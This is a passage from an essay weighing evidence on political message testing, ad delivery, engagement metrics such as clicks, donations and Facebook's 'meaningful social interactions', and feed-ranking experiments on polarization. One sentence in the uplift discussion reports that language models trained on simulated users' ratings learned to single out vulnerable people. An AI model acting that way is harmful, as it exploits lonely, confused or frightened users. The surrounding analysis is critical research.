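This skew could have arisen because conservatives hid or ignored the Sanders ad and the software adapted. To check, the researchers made three ads that looked identical to users, each with an American flag and a call to register to vote. The ads differed only in the page that Facebook's automatic checker was shown behind the link, which was Trump's website for one, Sanders's for another, and a voting information page for the third. The skew persisted, and the ad with the hidden Sanders page cost 1.5 times as much as the one with the hidden Trump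 page to reach the same number of conservatives. Facebook's software was therefore choosing who saw each ad partly by the content of the linked page, before users could react differently.

The skew did not appear when the team targeted political donors, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about them, and it tended to be weaker with larger audiences. The results also cover only the researchers' own ads in 2019. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 110,000 real campaign ads on Facebook and Instagram from the 2024 European Parliament elections, none of which targeted men or women specifically. After adjusting for content, age targeting and country, the gap between the male and female shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties' ads, or about three more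 men in every hundred viewers. The study is observational, so party choices that the data don't capture could explain some of the gap.

So Reyes could turn off all her own targeting and still reach mostly people who agree with her. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out that limiting advertisers' targeting leaves the platform to choose the audience.

### What personal data has added

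In surveys, matching ads to people by one well-chosen attribute has added between nothing and slightly more than the effect of the best single ad. Reyes's winning video moved voting intentions by 1.74 points. If the 70% gain on policy questions also held for candidates, targeting would add about 1.2 points in a survey, and far less on election day. Targeting by party registration, which many states record, might achieve most of that gain. There is little evidence that detailed personal profiles make a message much more persuasive.

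Data is more clearly useful for finding people who will act when asked. Ruth is a poor target for persuasion but a good one for fundraising, because she might give $20 if asked but would rarely think to otherwise. American campaigns must report larger donors by name, and Ali and colleagues used those public records to build Facebook audiences of Trump and Sanders donors.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that campaigns have widened the gap in contact between rich and poor people by using voting histories to choose whom to contact. In 2020, 83% of citizens with family incomes above $100,000 reported voting, compared with 53% of those below $30,000. If campaigns mainly contact people who have voted before, they will continue to miss many of those who most need encouragement to vote.

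An uplift score ranks people by how much a message changes what they do, whether or not the change is good for them. Someone may score highly because they are lonely, confused about money or easily frightened. Language models trained on simulated users' ratings have also learned to single out vulnerable people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) examined ads from the 2016 election that discouraged people from voting. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports that undisclosed advertisers aimed them heavily at specific demographic groups, and that people who saw them were less likely to vote than people who didn't. The ads were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may reflect whom the advertisers picked. But the study's point that averages can hide effects on small groups is sound. If an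 ad keeps 2% of a targeted group at home, and that group is 5% of the electorate, overall turnout falls by only 0.1 points, which most experiments would report as no effect.

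## What clicks, donations and shares select for

The metric determines what kind of draft wins a message test. Most organizations choose a proxy they can collect cheaply within hours, such as clicks, donations or shares. The proxy fails when the winning draft does worse than a losing draft on the outcome the organization wanted.

### Two headlines and two winners

Suppose a news site has an article about hospital closures in Dana Reyes's district. It tests two headlines, each on 10,000 randomly chosen readers, and asks everyone who clicks whether the article was worth their time.

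| | "Three county hospitals may close by spring" | "You won't believe what they're doing to your hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 120 | 180 |
| Satisfied readers | 90 (75%) | 72 (40%) |
| Disappointed readers | 30 | 108 |

The second headline gets 50% more clicks, a gap much too large to be due to chance. The first leaves more readers satisfied and far fewer disappointed. Both lead to the same article, so the difference in satisfaction must come from what each headline made people expect and which people it attracted. A site that records only clicks will publish the second headline, and its writers will produce more like it.

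The damage depends on how clicks and satisfaction go together across many headlines. Suppose the site tests K headlines for every story, measures clicks accurately and keeps the one with the most. If r is the correlation between clicks and satisfaction, and both follow a bell curve, the winner's satisfaction will on average differ from a typical headline's by

r × m_K standard deviations,

where m_K is the same factor as in the formula for choosing the best of K ads. With ten headlines and a correlation of 0.5, satisfaction rises by 0.77 standard deviations, and clicks are a decent proxy. With a correlation of −0.3, it falls by 0.46. Testing a hundred headlines instead of ten then makes matters worse, with a fall of 0.75, because the extra drafts only improve the search for clicks.

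### Negative words in Upworthy's headlines

Much of the public evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that pioneered clickbait. Its editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones on its visitors. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published the results of 32,487 of the site's experiments.

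Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, studied 22,743 of these tests, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered about 105,000 headline versions, which visitors saw more than 370 million times. The researchers kept the 12,448 tests in which the headline varied. They counted negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love", and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

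Those are relative changes to a small number. The average headline was clicked by 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would bring that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 viewers. Headlines for the same story often differed by much more. In one test, 0.92% of viewers clicked a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work, while 0.21% clicked one that appealed to their support for the troops. In another, a marijuana joke beat a headline promising a speaker who would anger both sides. Adding a negative word therefore won't make up for a dull headline, but a small, steady advantage adds up at a site that runs thousands of tests and keeps the winners.

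People also seem to click on different kinds of negativity than they share. Earlier studies had linked anger, fear and moral language to sharing. Robertson and colleagues found that sadness words raised clicks, fear words and moral words lowered them, and anger words had no clear effect. They suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they also think about their reputation and their group. The result for anger is not settled, because a further exploratory analysis linked language expressing outrage to more clicks.

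Upworthy randomized whole headlines, not single words. An editor who wrote a more negative version may also have made it more concrete or surprising, so some of the 2.3% could be due to those qualities. Matias (2024) also reports that 22% of the archive's tests, from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have been random. The likely cause was a cache of ready-made pages, which may have shown everyone the same headline for a while before moving on to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

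The archive doesn't establish that testing made the news more negative. It has no comparison group of similar sites that didn't test, and positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's own headlines. But Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so the evidence does show that negative wording attracted clicks even from an audience that had come for positive stories. Later headlines got fewer clicks than early ones, much as the Obama campaign's winning email tricks became less effective over time.

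### Fundraising emails and pre-ticked boxes

Donations are closer than clicks to what a campaign wants, because campaigns need money. But a donation total doesn't distinguish between a supporter who was glad to give and one who misunderstood the request.

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), by Mathur and colleagues, examined more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 American election cycle. The researchers looked for six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive recipients through the layout of the inbox, for instance by making the sender's name look like part of an ongoing conversation. The median sender used these in 5% of emails. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, play on curiosity and pressure without directly lying. The median sender used these in 37% of emails.

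Mathur and colleagues collected emails at different locations in the United States and showed that senders were refining manipulative tactics through A/B tests. This doesn't establish that testing led campaigns to use those tactics in the first place, since a campaign could have copied a fake deadline from a rival and used tests only to polish the wording. The researchers also couldn't tell from the emails they collected how many other people opened them or how much money they raised.

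In 2021, a New York Times investigation by Shane Goldmacher exposed a more serious case. The Australian broadcaster SBS republished it as *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars*. Around March 2020, Trump's campaign added a pre-ticked box to its donation page that made gifts repeat every month unless donors noticed and unticked it. In June, the campaign and the Republican National Committee tested a second pre-ticked box, known internally as a "money bomb", which took an additional donation. An early trial came just before Trump's birthday on June 14, which became the campaign's best day yet for online donations. In September, the campaign changed the first box from monthly to weekly. By October, some versions put nine lines of bold text ahead of the notice about weekly withdrawals.

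Stacy Blatt, a 63-year-old in hospice care who lived on less than $1,000 a month, gave $500 that September. The campaign withdrew $3,000 in under 30 days, and Blatt's rent and utility payments bounced.

In 2020, the Trump and Biden operations refunded almost the same share of their online donations until Trump's birthday (2.18% and 2.17%). For the rest of the year, Trump's rate was 12.29% and Biden's was 2.24%. In the last two and a half months of 2020, Trump's campaign and its party accounts issued more than 530,000 online refunds worth $64.3 million, while the Biden side issued 37,000 worth $5.6 million. Trump's refunds totaled $122.7 million. The New York Times later counted another $12.8 million in the first half of 2021, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Donation Tactics Led to Millions in Refunds* (2021).

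WinRed, the company that processed the donations, replied that it emailed donors before repeat withdrawals and had adopted a practice from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Some Democratic groups did use pre-ticked boxes, though their refund rates were far lower. A Trump spokesman said that donors had filed formal disputes with their card companies over only 0.87% of transactions.

In *Dark defaults*, Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra money the boxes brought in, which refund totals don't show, by comparing campaigns that switched to weekly boxes at different times. If donations jump at a campaign that has just added the box, but not at campaigns that haven't, the box is the likely cause. They estimated that the boxes raised over $43 million and led to almost $3 million in refund requests. Only weekly recurring donations went up, which suggests that many donors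 hadn't meant to give every week. The refund figure is much smaller than Goldmacher's because it estimates only the refunds caused by the weekly default, while the newspaper counted refunds made for any reason, including gifts above the legal limit and the second box.

On these estimates, a campaign that subtracted refunds from donations would still have chosen the box. It would have come out about $40 million ahead, because most of the people who gave by default never asked for their money back. Some were content to give, and others probably never noticed. The campaign would have had to ask donors whether they had meant to give weekly to tell the two groups apart, and it had little reason to do so.

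Testing probably helped the practice spread, though the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that the boxes affected donations. Goldmacher describes constant experimentation and spectacular results from a trial of the second box around the candidate's birthday, but a campaign can expect extra donations then anyway. Nobody has published a randomized test by the campaign comparing the boxes with an ordinary form. The campaign was also short of cash and might have used the boxes without testing them.

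### Posts that users engage with and posts they want

Social networks apply the same kind of selection to their users' posts. Feed-ranking software decides which posts each user sees first, usually by predicting engagement. A post that people are likely to answer or share reaches more of them, as the winning email in a test does.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose with the tweets users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged each author's emotions and politics,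 reported how each tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would seem angrier than a recent one about 63% of the time (50% would mean no difference), and about 70% of the time among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

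Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement had some value as a proxy for what they wanted. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, choosing a feed by time spent would have led to a different choice than surveying users.

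The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study examined the software at only one point in time, before the company became X. Milli and colleagues also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Still, the comparison with recent tweets from the accounts the same users followed rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people see angry posts because they follow angry accounts.

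It is less clear that hostility itself attracts the engagement. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about their own. But in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds, and neither change significantly affected how often people reshared or liked posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking that favors engagement might therefore promote hostile posts mostly because they are political.

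### How parties adapted to Facebook's new metric

In these examples, the test selects among messages already written. Over time, writers learn which messages win and write more like them. Facebook's change of metric in 2018 is the best-known case of this.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would promote interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He presented this as good for users' well-being and said he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, showed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

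The new metric was "meaningful social interactions". In the internal point system, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Suppose Reyes's page posts a photo from a hospital visit that gets 300 likes and two long comments, then an attack on her opponent that gets 50 likes, 40 angry emojis and 30 long comments. Before multipliers, the photo earns 360 points and the attack earns 1,150. The formula gives no extra points for anger, but people who are arguing write a lot of comments.

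Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had an interest in blaming it. But Facebook's own data scientists also wrote in a memo that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

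The political evidence comes mostly from an internal report of April 2019, in which Facebook researchers recorded what European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and said Facebook's new ranking was the reason. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works". Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

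These statements show what party staff believed, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks. The Washington Post checked the Polish claim against public posts, in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Dominik Batorski, founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that one major party, Civic Platform, turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the ranking changed. Its main rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The Facebook report didn't name the party that gave the 80% figure, and Batorski's data left out the unofficial pages where parties make many of their attacks, so the claim could still be true, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

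The same analysis does support the parties' account of the incentive. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts seemed to do well in Poland, while afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and Polish politics was growing more bitter anyway. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain the rise by themselves. In the United States, researchers who found that local Republican parties gained after the change told Engadget that they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

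A newer study suggests that the 2018 change also affected the share of posts that were political. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They report that the political share rose sharply after the change because non-political content shrank, which fits Peretti's complaint about self-care and animals. The data cover what was posted, not what appeared in users' feeds, and a larger share of political posts doesn't necessarily mean that the posts were angrier.

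There is good evidence that Facebook's metric favored posts that started arguments, since the company's own staff found this and had no reason to invent it. The evidence that the metric made parties more negative is weaker, and rests on what the parties themselves said. Facebook's spokesman objected that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair objection to blaming the ranking for polarization as a whole, but the ranking could still have changed what parties posted.

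### Choosing a better metric

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and reply that the problem is the choice of metric. If a site picks the wrong headline when it goes by clicks, it should measure something else.

One alternative is to wait longer and measure whether people come back. Milli and colleagues describe research on ranking systems that use return visits to infer what people value on reflection. In the headline example, some of the 108 disappointed readers might stop visiting, and a long enough test would detect the loss. But in Facebook's tests in August 2018, the new ranking mostly increased the number of daily users, while many users said in surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had dropped. People may keep returning to a site they like less, especially if their friends are on it.

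Another alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues took roughly twenty tweets per participant and kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because this removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and the tilt toward the reader's own side did not increase. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, so it's hard to know how well this would work on a full feed.

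Companies can also build the outcome they want into the ranking. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared a feed ranked by engagement, a feed of the latest posts, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific users while promoting constructive dialogue. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This approach requires someone to decide what counts as toxic or constructive, which is more contentious than counting clicks.

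The obvious improvement for campaigns is to test whether messages change opinions, as Swayable does. Tone and emotion had no consistent link with persuasion in Swayable's archive, so a campaign that selects for persuasion has no general reason to drift toward gloom or outrage. A campaign might therefore air calm television ads but send frantic emails, because it tests the ads on opinion and the emails on donations. However, a false claim that changes minds scores as well on an opinion test as a true one.

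Better metrics are usually harder to collect. The news site gets click counts for free, but if only 5% of the people who clicked answered its question, it would have six answers for one headline and nine for the other, too few to tell which left readers happier. Reyes can count donations overnight, but she has to pay respondents for an opinion test.

A company may also have to accept a worse result on its main metric. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020, but in the Reyes example the attack would still have earned 950 points if comments had kept their value. In spring 2020, the company stopped boosting posts on civic and health topics for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after early tests showed that the change reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing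 it, but according to the internal memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of meaningful social interactions. Parties had been writing for the 2018 metric for more than three years by August 2021, when Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

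## Measured effects on opinion, polarization and trust

Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's ranking chose left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents, but a longer experiment is needed to show whether such feelings last. Researchers have removed political ads from people's feeds, turned feed ranking on and off, and paid people to leave Facebook for weeks. Most of these experiments measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

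The results bear only indirectly on the claim that message testing harmed public life, because none of the experiments distinguished messages that had won a test from untested ones. But if all the political ads in a feed together have little effect, the tested ads probably don't have a large effect.

### Six weeks without political ads

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports an experiment that removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Working with Facebook's owner, Meta, the researchers randomly assigned 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users to keep or lose the ads. Other ads replaced the ones removed. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week, although half saw about nine or fewer. Unlike a Swayable test, the experiment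 measured the combined effect of every political ad in the feed, from both parties. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, opinions of Trump, or the belief that elections are free and fair. For knowledge, perceived legitimacy and both measures of polarization, the 95% intervals rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It would also equal about two years of average growth in American affective polarization since 1978, which an earlier study put at 0.021 standard deviations a year. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect, but not a smaller one that would matter if it recurred at every election. The paper gives the limit for turnout as 0.0069 percentage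 points, but this is almost certainly a proportion, equal to 0.69 points, because the researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 1.5 points.

On Facebook, a third group lost only the "list-targeted" ads. Campaigns direct these ads by uploading a list of names, by targeting people who have visited their websites, or by asking Facebook to find users similar to people they already know. List-targeted ads made up 62% of the political ads that the control group saw and, on the narrower of the paper's two definitions, 90% of the presidential ones. Removing them cut presidential ads from 4.7 a week to 0.55 and again had no reliable effect on any main outcome.

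The one result that stood out was a rise in support for Trump in the group without list-targeted ads, equivalent to 1.4 people in every hundred switching from Biden. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to chance, with good reason. They tested many outcomes, some of which will look significant by luck. Removing all political ads had no such effect, and the apparent shift came mostly from people who would have seen few ads anyway.

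The ads probably changed few minds because few were meant to persuade. Under the narrower definition, 89% of the presidential ads that partisans saw came from their own side. Under the broader one, 46% of presidential ads asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than decided voters. Campaigns mostly used Facebook to reach people like Ruth, the loyal Democrat in Dana Reyes's district, rather than independents like Mai. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about campaigns that target persuadable voters.

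The experiment also doesn't show that the ads were a waste of money. Under the broader definition, the best estimate was a gain of 14 net votes for a party per $1,000 of Facebook advertising, with an interval from −1 to 30. An earlier study of television ads estimated about six votes per $1,000. Facebook ads could gain more votes per dollar than television ads and still have little effect on the electorate as a whole. The gain from choosing the best of ten ads would be a fraction of the ads' total effect, so even an experiment this large couldn't detect it.

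### Facebook without its ranking, and life without Facebook

The ad experiment was part of a larger project on the 2020 election, in which academics worked with Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment from the project, which replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization, political knowledge and opinions on issues did not change significantly over three months.

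This is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it first appears, because the new feed changed several things at once. On Facebook, people saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On both platforms, they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Some of these changes might reduce polarization and others might increase it, so the lack of an overall effect could be the result of opposing effects cancelling out.

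A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, and their polarization did not change significantly.

Leaving a platform is a much bigger change than reordering its feed. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) offered randomly chosen users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. The control group received $25 to deactivate theirs for one week. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who all normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

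Quitting Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.062. The result alone would narrowly pass the usual 5% significance test, but it failed the stricter test that the team had chosen in advance to account for the number of outcomes. Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations, mostly because people who had left Facebook posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were also worse at telling real news events from invented ones, but were less likely to believe three false claims in circulation, including that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast.

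An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues found no such effect in 2020. They suggest that leaving one platform makes less difference in a presidential election because people hear so much about politics elsewhere.

### Turning X's ranking on

Guess and colleagues switched off the ranked feed for people who already had one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching it on as well as off. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. That summer, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all,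 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Among the 1,206 who had started with the chronological feed, turning the ranking on moved political views to the right:

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of issues that Republicans prioritize, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) |
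| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) |

The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller than these estimates. New users of the ranked feed came to see current events a little more as Republicans did, but their party loyalty and affective polarization (hostility to the other side) did not change.

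Turning the ranking off did not reverse the effect of turning it on, which had moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. If turning it off had the opposite effect, the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed should have moved 0.12 to the left. The estimate was 0.02 to the right, and the paper's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

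Gauthier and colleagues trace this result to the accounts that people follow. In the posts they collected, X's ranked feed contained more from political activists than the chronological one did (27% against 22%), far less from news outlets (11% against 27%), and somewhat more conservative content (17% against 15%). People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

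Suppose the ranking shows Mai a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later turns the ranking off, she will still see his posts, now in chronological order. An experiment that compares her with someone who kept the ranking will find little difference, because both are still reading the activist.

Part of the asymmetry might come from differences between the participants rather than between the feeds. Participants had chosen their original setting, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences left the results unchanged, but the team couldn't adjust for traits it hadn't measured, such as wanting control over what one sees. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. They depend on what X promoted in 2023, and its owner can change what it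 promotes at any time.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole ranking system on or off changes many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity*, the experiment that found no significant effect on likes or reshares, changed only the position of hostile political posts. Its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that sent each new batch of posts to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and the extension moved posts that had at least four of them.

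After three days with unchanged feeds, 727 participants took part in an experiment on seeing fewer hostile posts, and 529 in one on seeing more. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged. A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization.

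Both intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer, and 0.17 to 4.79 colder), so either result alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing together because they point in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Participants were also unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in questions that people answered while scrolling.

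The extension also lets researchers run experiments like this without a platform's cooperation. They usually need that cooperation and rarely get it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) from CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Even when a company cooperates, its own decisions can interfere. Allcott's team had planned to keep political ads out of feeds until December 2020, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing such ads to anyone after the election.

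In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension for much longer, six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or to get one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, political posts that both parties' supporters might value, or posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

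Together, the five feeds reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has typically grown by 0.6 degrees a year. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so calmer feeds don't always reduce engagement. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the platforms on their phones still saw ordinary feeds there.

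### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments look less contradictory when the sizes of their estimates are compared:

| Experiment | What changed | For how long | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, ads | No political ads on Facebook or Instagram | 6 weeks | None detected; anything above 0.043 standard deviations ruled out |
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
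| Allcott and colleagues, deactivation | No Facebook | 6 weeks | Down 0.031 standard deviations, not significant after adjustment |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative feeds on three platforms | 6 months | Down 0.027 standard deviations |

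Leaving Facebook had nearly the same estimated effect as using one of Stray's alternative feeds, though one paper describes the effect as close to zero and the other as a reduction in polarization. The ad experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. On this evidence, changing one person's social media use for a few weeks or months probably alters their feelings about the parties by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, or not at all.

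The effect of changing a feed also depends on which posts are removed. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, and Gauthier's participants who turned the ranking off kept reading the activists they followed. Piccardi's extension, which had an effect, cut hostile posts by 91% and left the rest alone. Its users saw fewer of the most hostile posts, including those from accounts they had chosen to follow.

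The platforms differ too. About half the posts that Gauthier's team collected from X were political. Facebook is less of a political forum, and Cunningham writes in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that it had already sharply reduced partisan content before the 2020 experiments began. Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, wrote the analysis for the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety.

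People may change their minds about recent news more readily than about a party they have long disliked. That would explain why X's ranking of posts changed people's opinions on the investigations into Trump but not their feelings about the parties. A study that measures only polarization could miss this kind of effect.

### Trust in government, elections and platforms

Many political ads attack somebody, and researchers have studied negative campaigning for decades. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, by Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, is a meta-analysis of 111 studies completed by mid-2006, before most campaigns tested messages online. It converts each study's findings to a common scale and averages them.

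Studies of negative campaigning offer no reliable evidence that attacks win votes. Attacks made people like the target less, by 0.14 standard deviations, but hurt the attacker's image more, by 0.21 standard deviations. Turnout hardly changed. People exposed to more negative campaigning had slightly less trust in government (0.07 standard deviations) and slightly less sense that they could influence politics (0.04). These effects were small but consistent across studies, and they grew with the number of negative ads people saw.

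The evidence on trust comes from only 11 studies with about 10,000 participants. Lau and colleagues note that news coverage of negative ads may do more of the damage than the ads themselves. A later summary, the Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, describes a growing consensus that attacks harm democracy and do little to help the attacker, but it relies partly on Lau and colleagues' meta-analysis.

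If that is right, some of the harm falls on opponents and the government when a campaign chooses messages by a metric that rewards attacks, as shares or comments may.

The Meta experiments found no comparable loss of trust. Neither removing political ads nor leaving Facebook changed people's belief that elections are free and fair by more than about 0.04 standard deviations. These results are consistent with the older research because most presidential ads in 2020 were meant to raise money or collect contact details from supporters, and believing that votes are counted honestly is different from trusting the government.

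People who left Facebook for six weeks trusted political information from it slightly less afterwards, and the same was true of Instagram. Their trust in other news sources did not change. The researchers suggest that time away made people more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing. Surveys of current users may therefore overstate how much they would trust a platform on reflection.

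Learning that a campaign has targeted you could reduce trust, even if the ad itself had no effect. In a 2020 Pew survey cited in the ad study, more than three quarters of Americans said that social media companies should not use people's data to target political ads, and over half wanted no political ads on the platforms at all. But people who object to targeting in a survey may not mind when it happens to them. A better test would show everyone the same ad, tell a random half that the campaign had picked them from a list, and then ask everyone how much they trust the campaign. The 2020 ad experiment didn't measure this effect, because it removed targeted ads without telling anyone that it was about ads.

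### Effects that reach the control group

All these experiments compare people who live in the same country, hear the same candidates and often know people in the other group. Any effect that ads or feeds have on everyone at once therefore does not show up in the comparison.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *x* be a person's own exposure to angry posts and *X* the average exposure in the whole population. If hostility toward the other party depends on both, then

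hostility = *a* × *x* + *b* × *X* + everything else.

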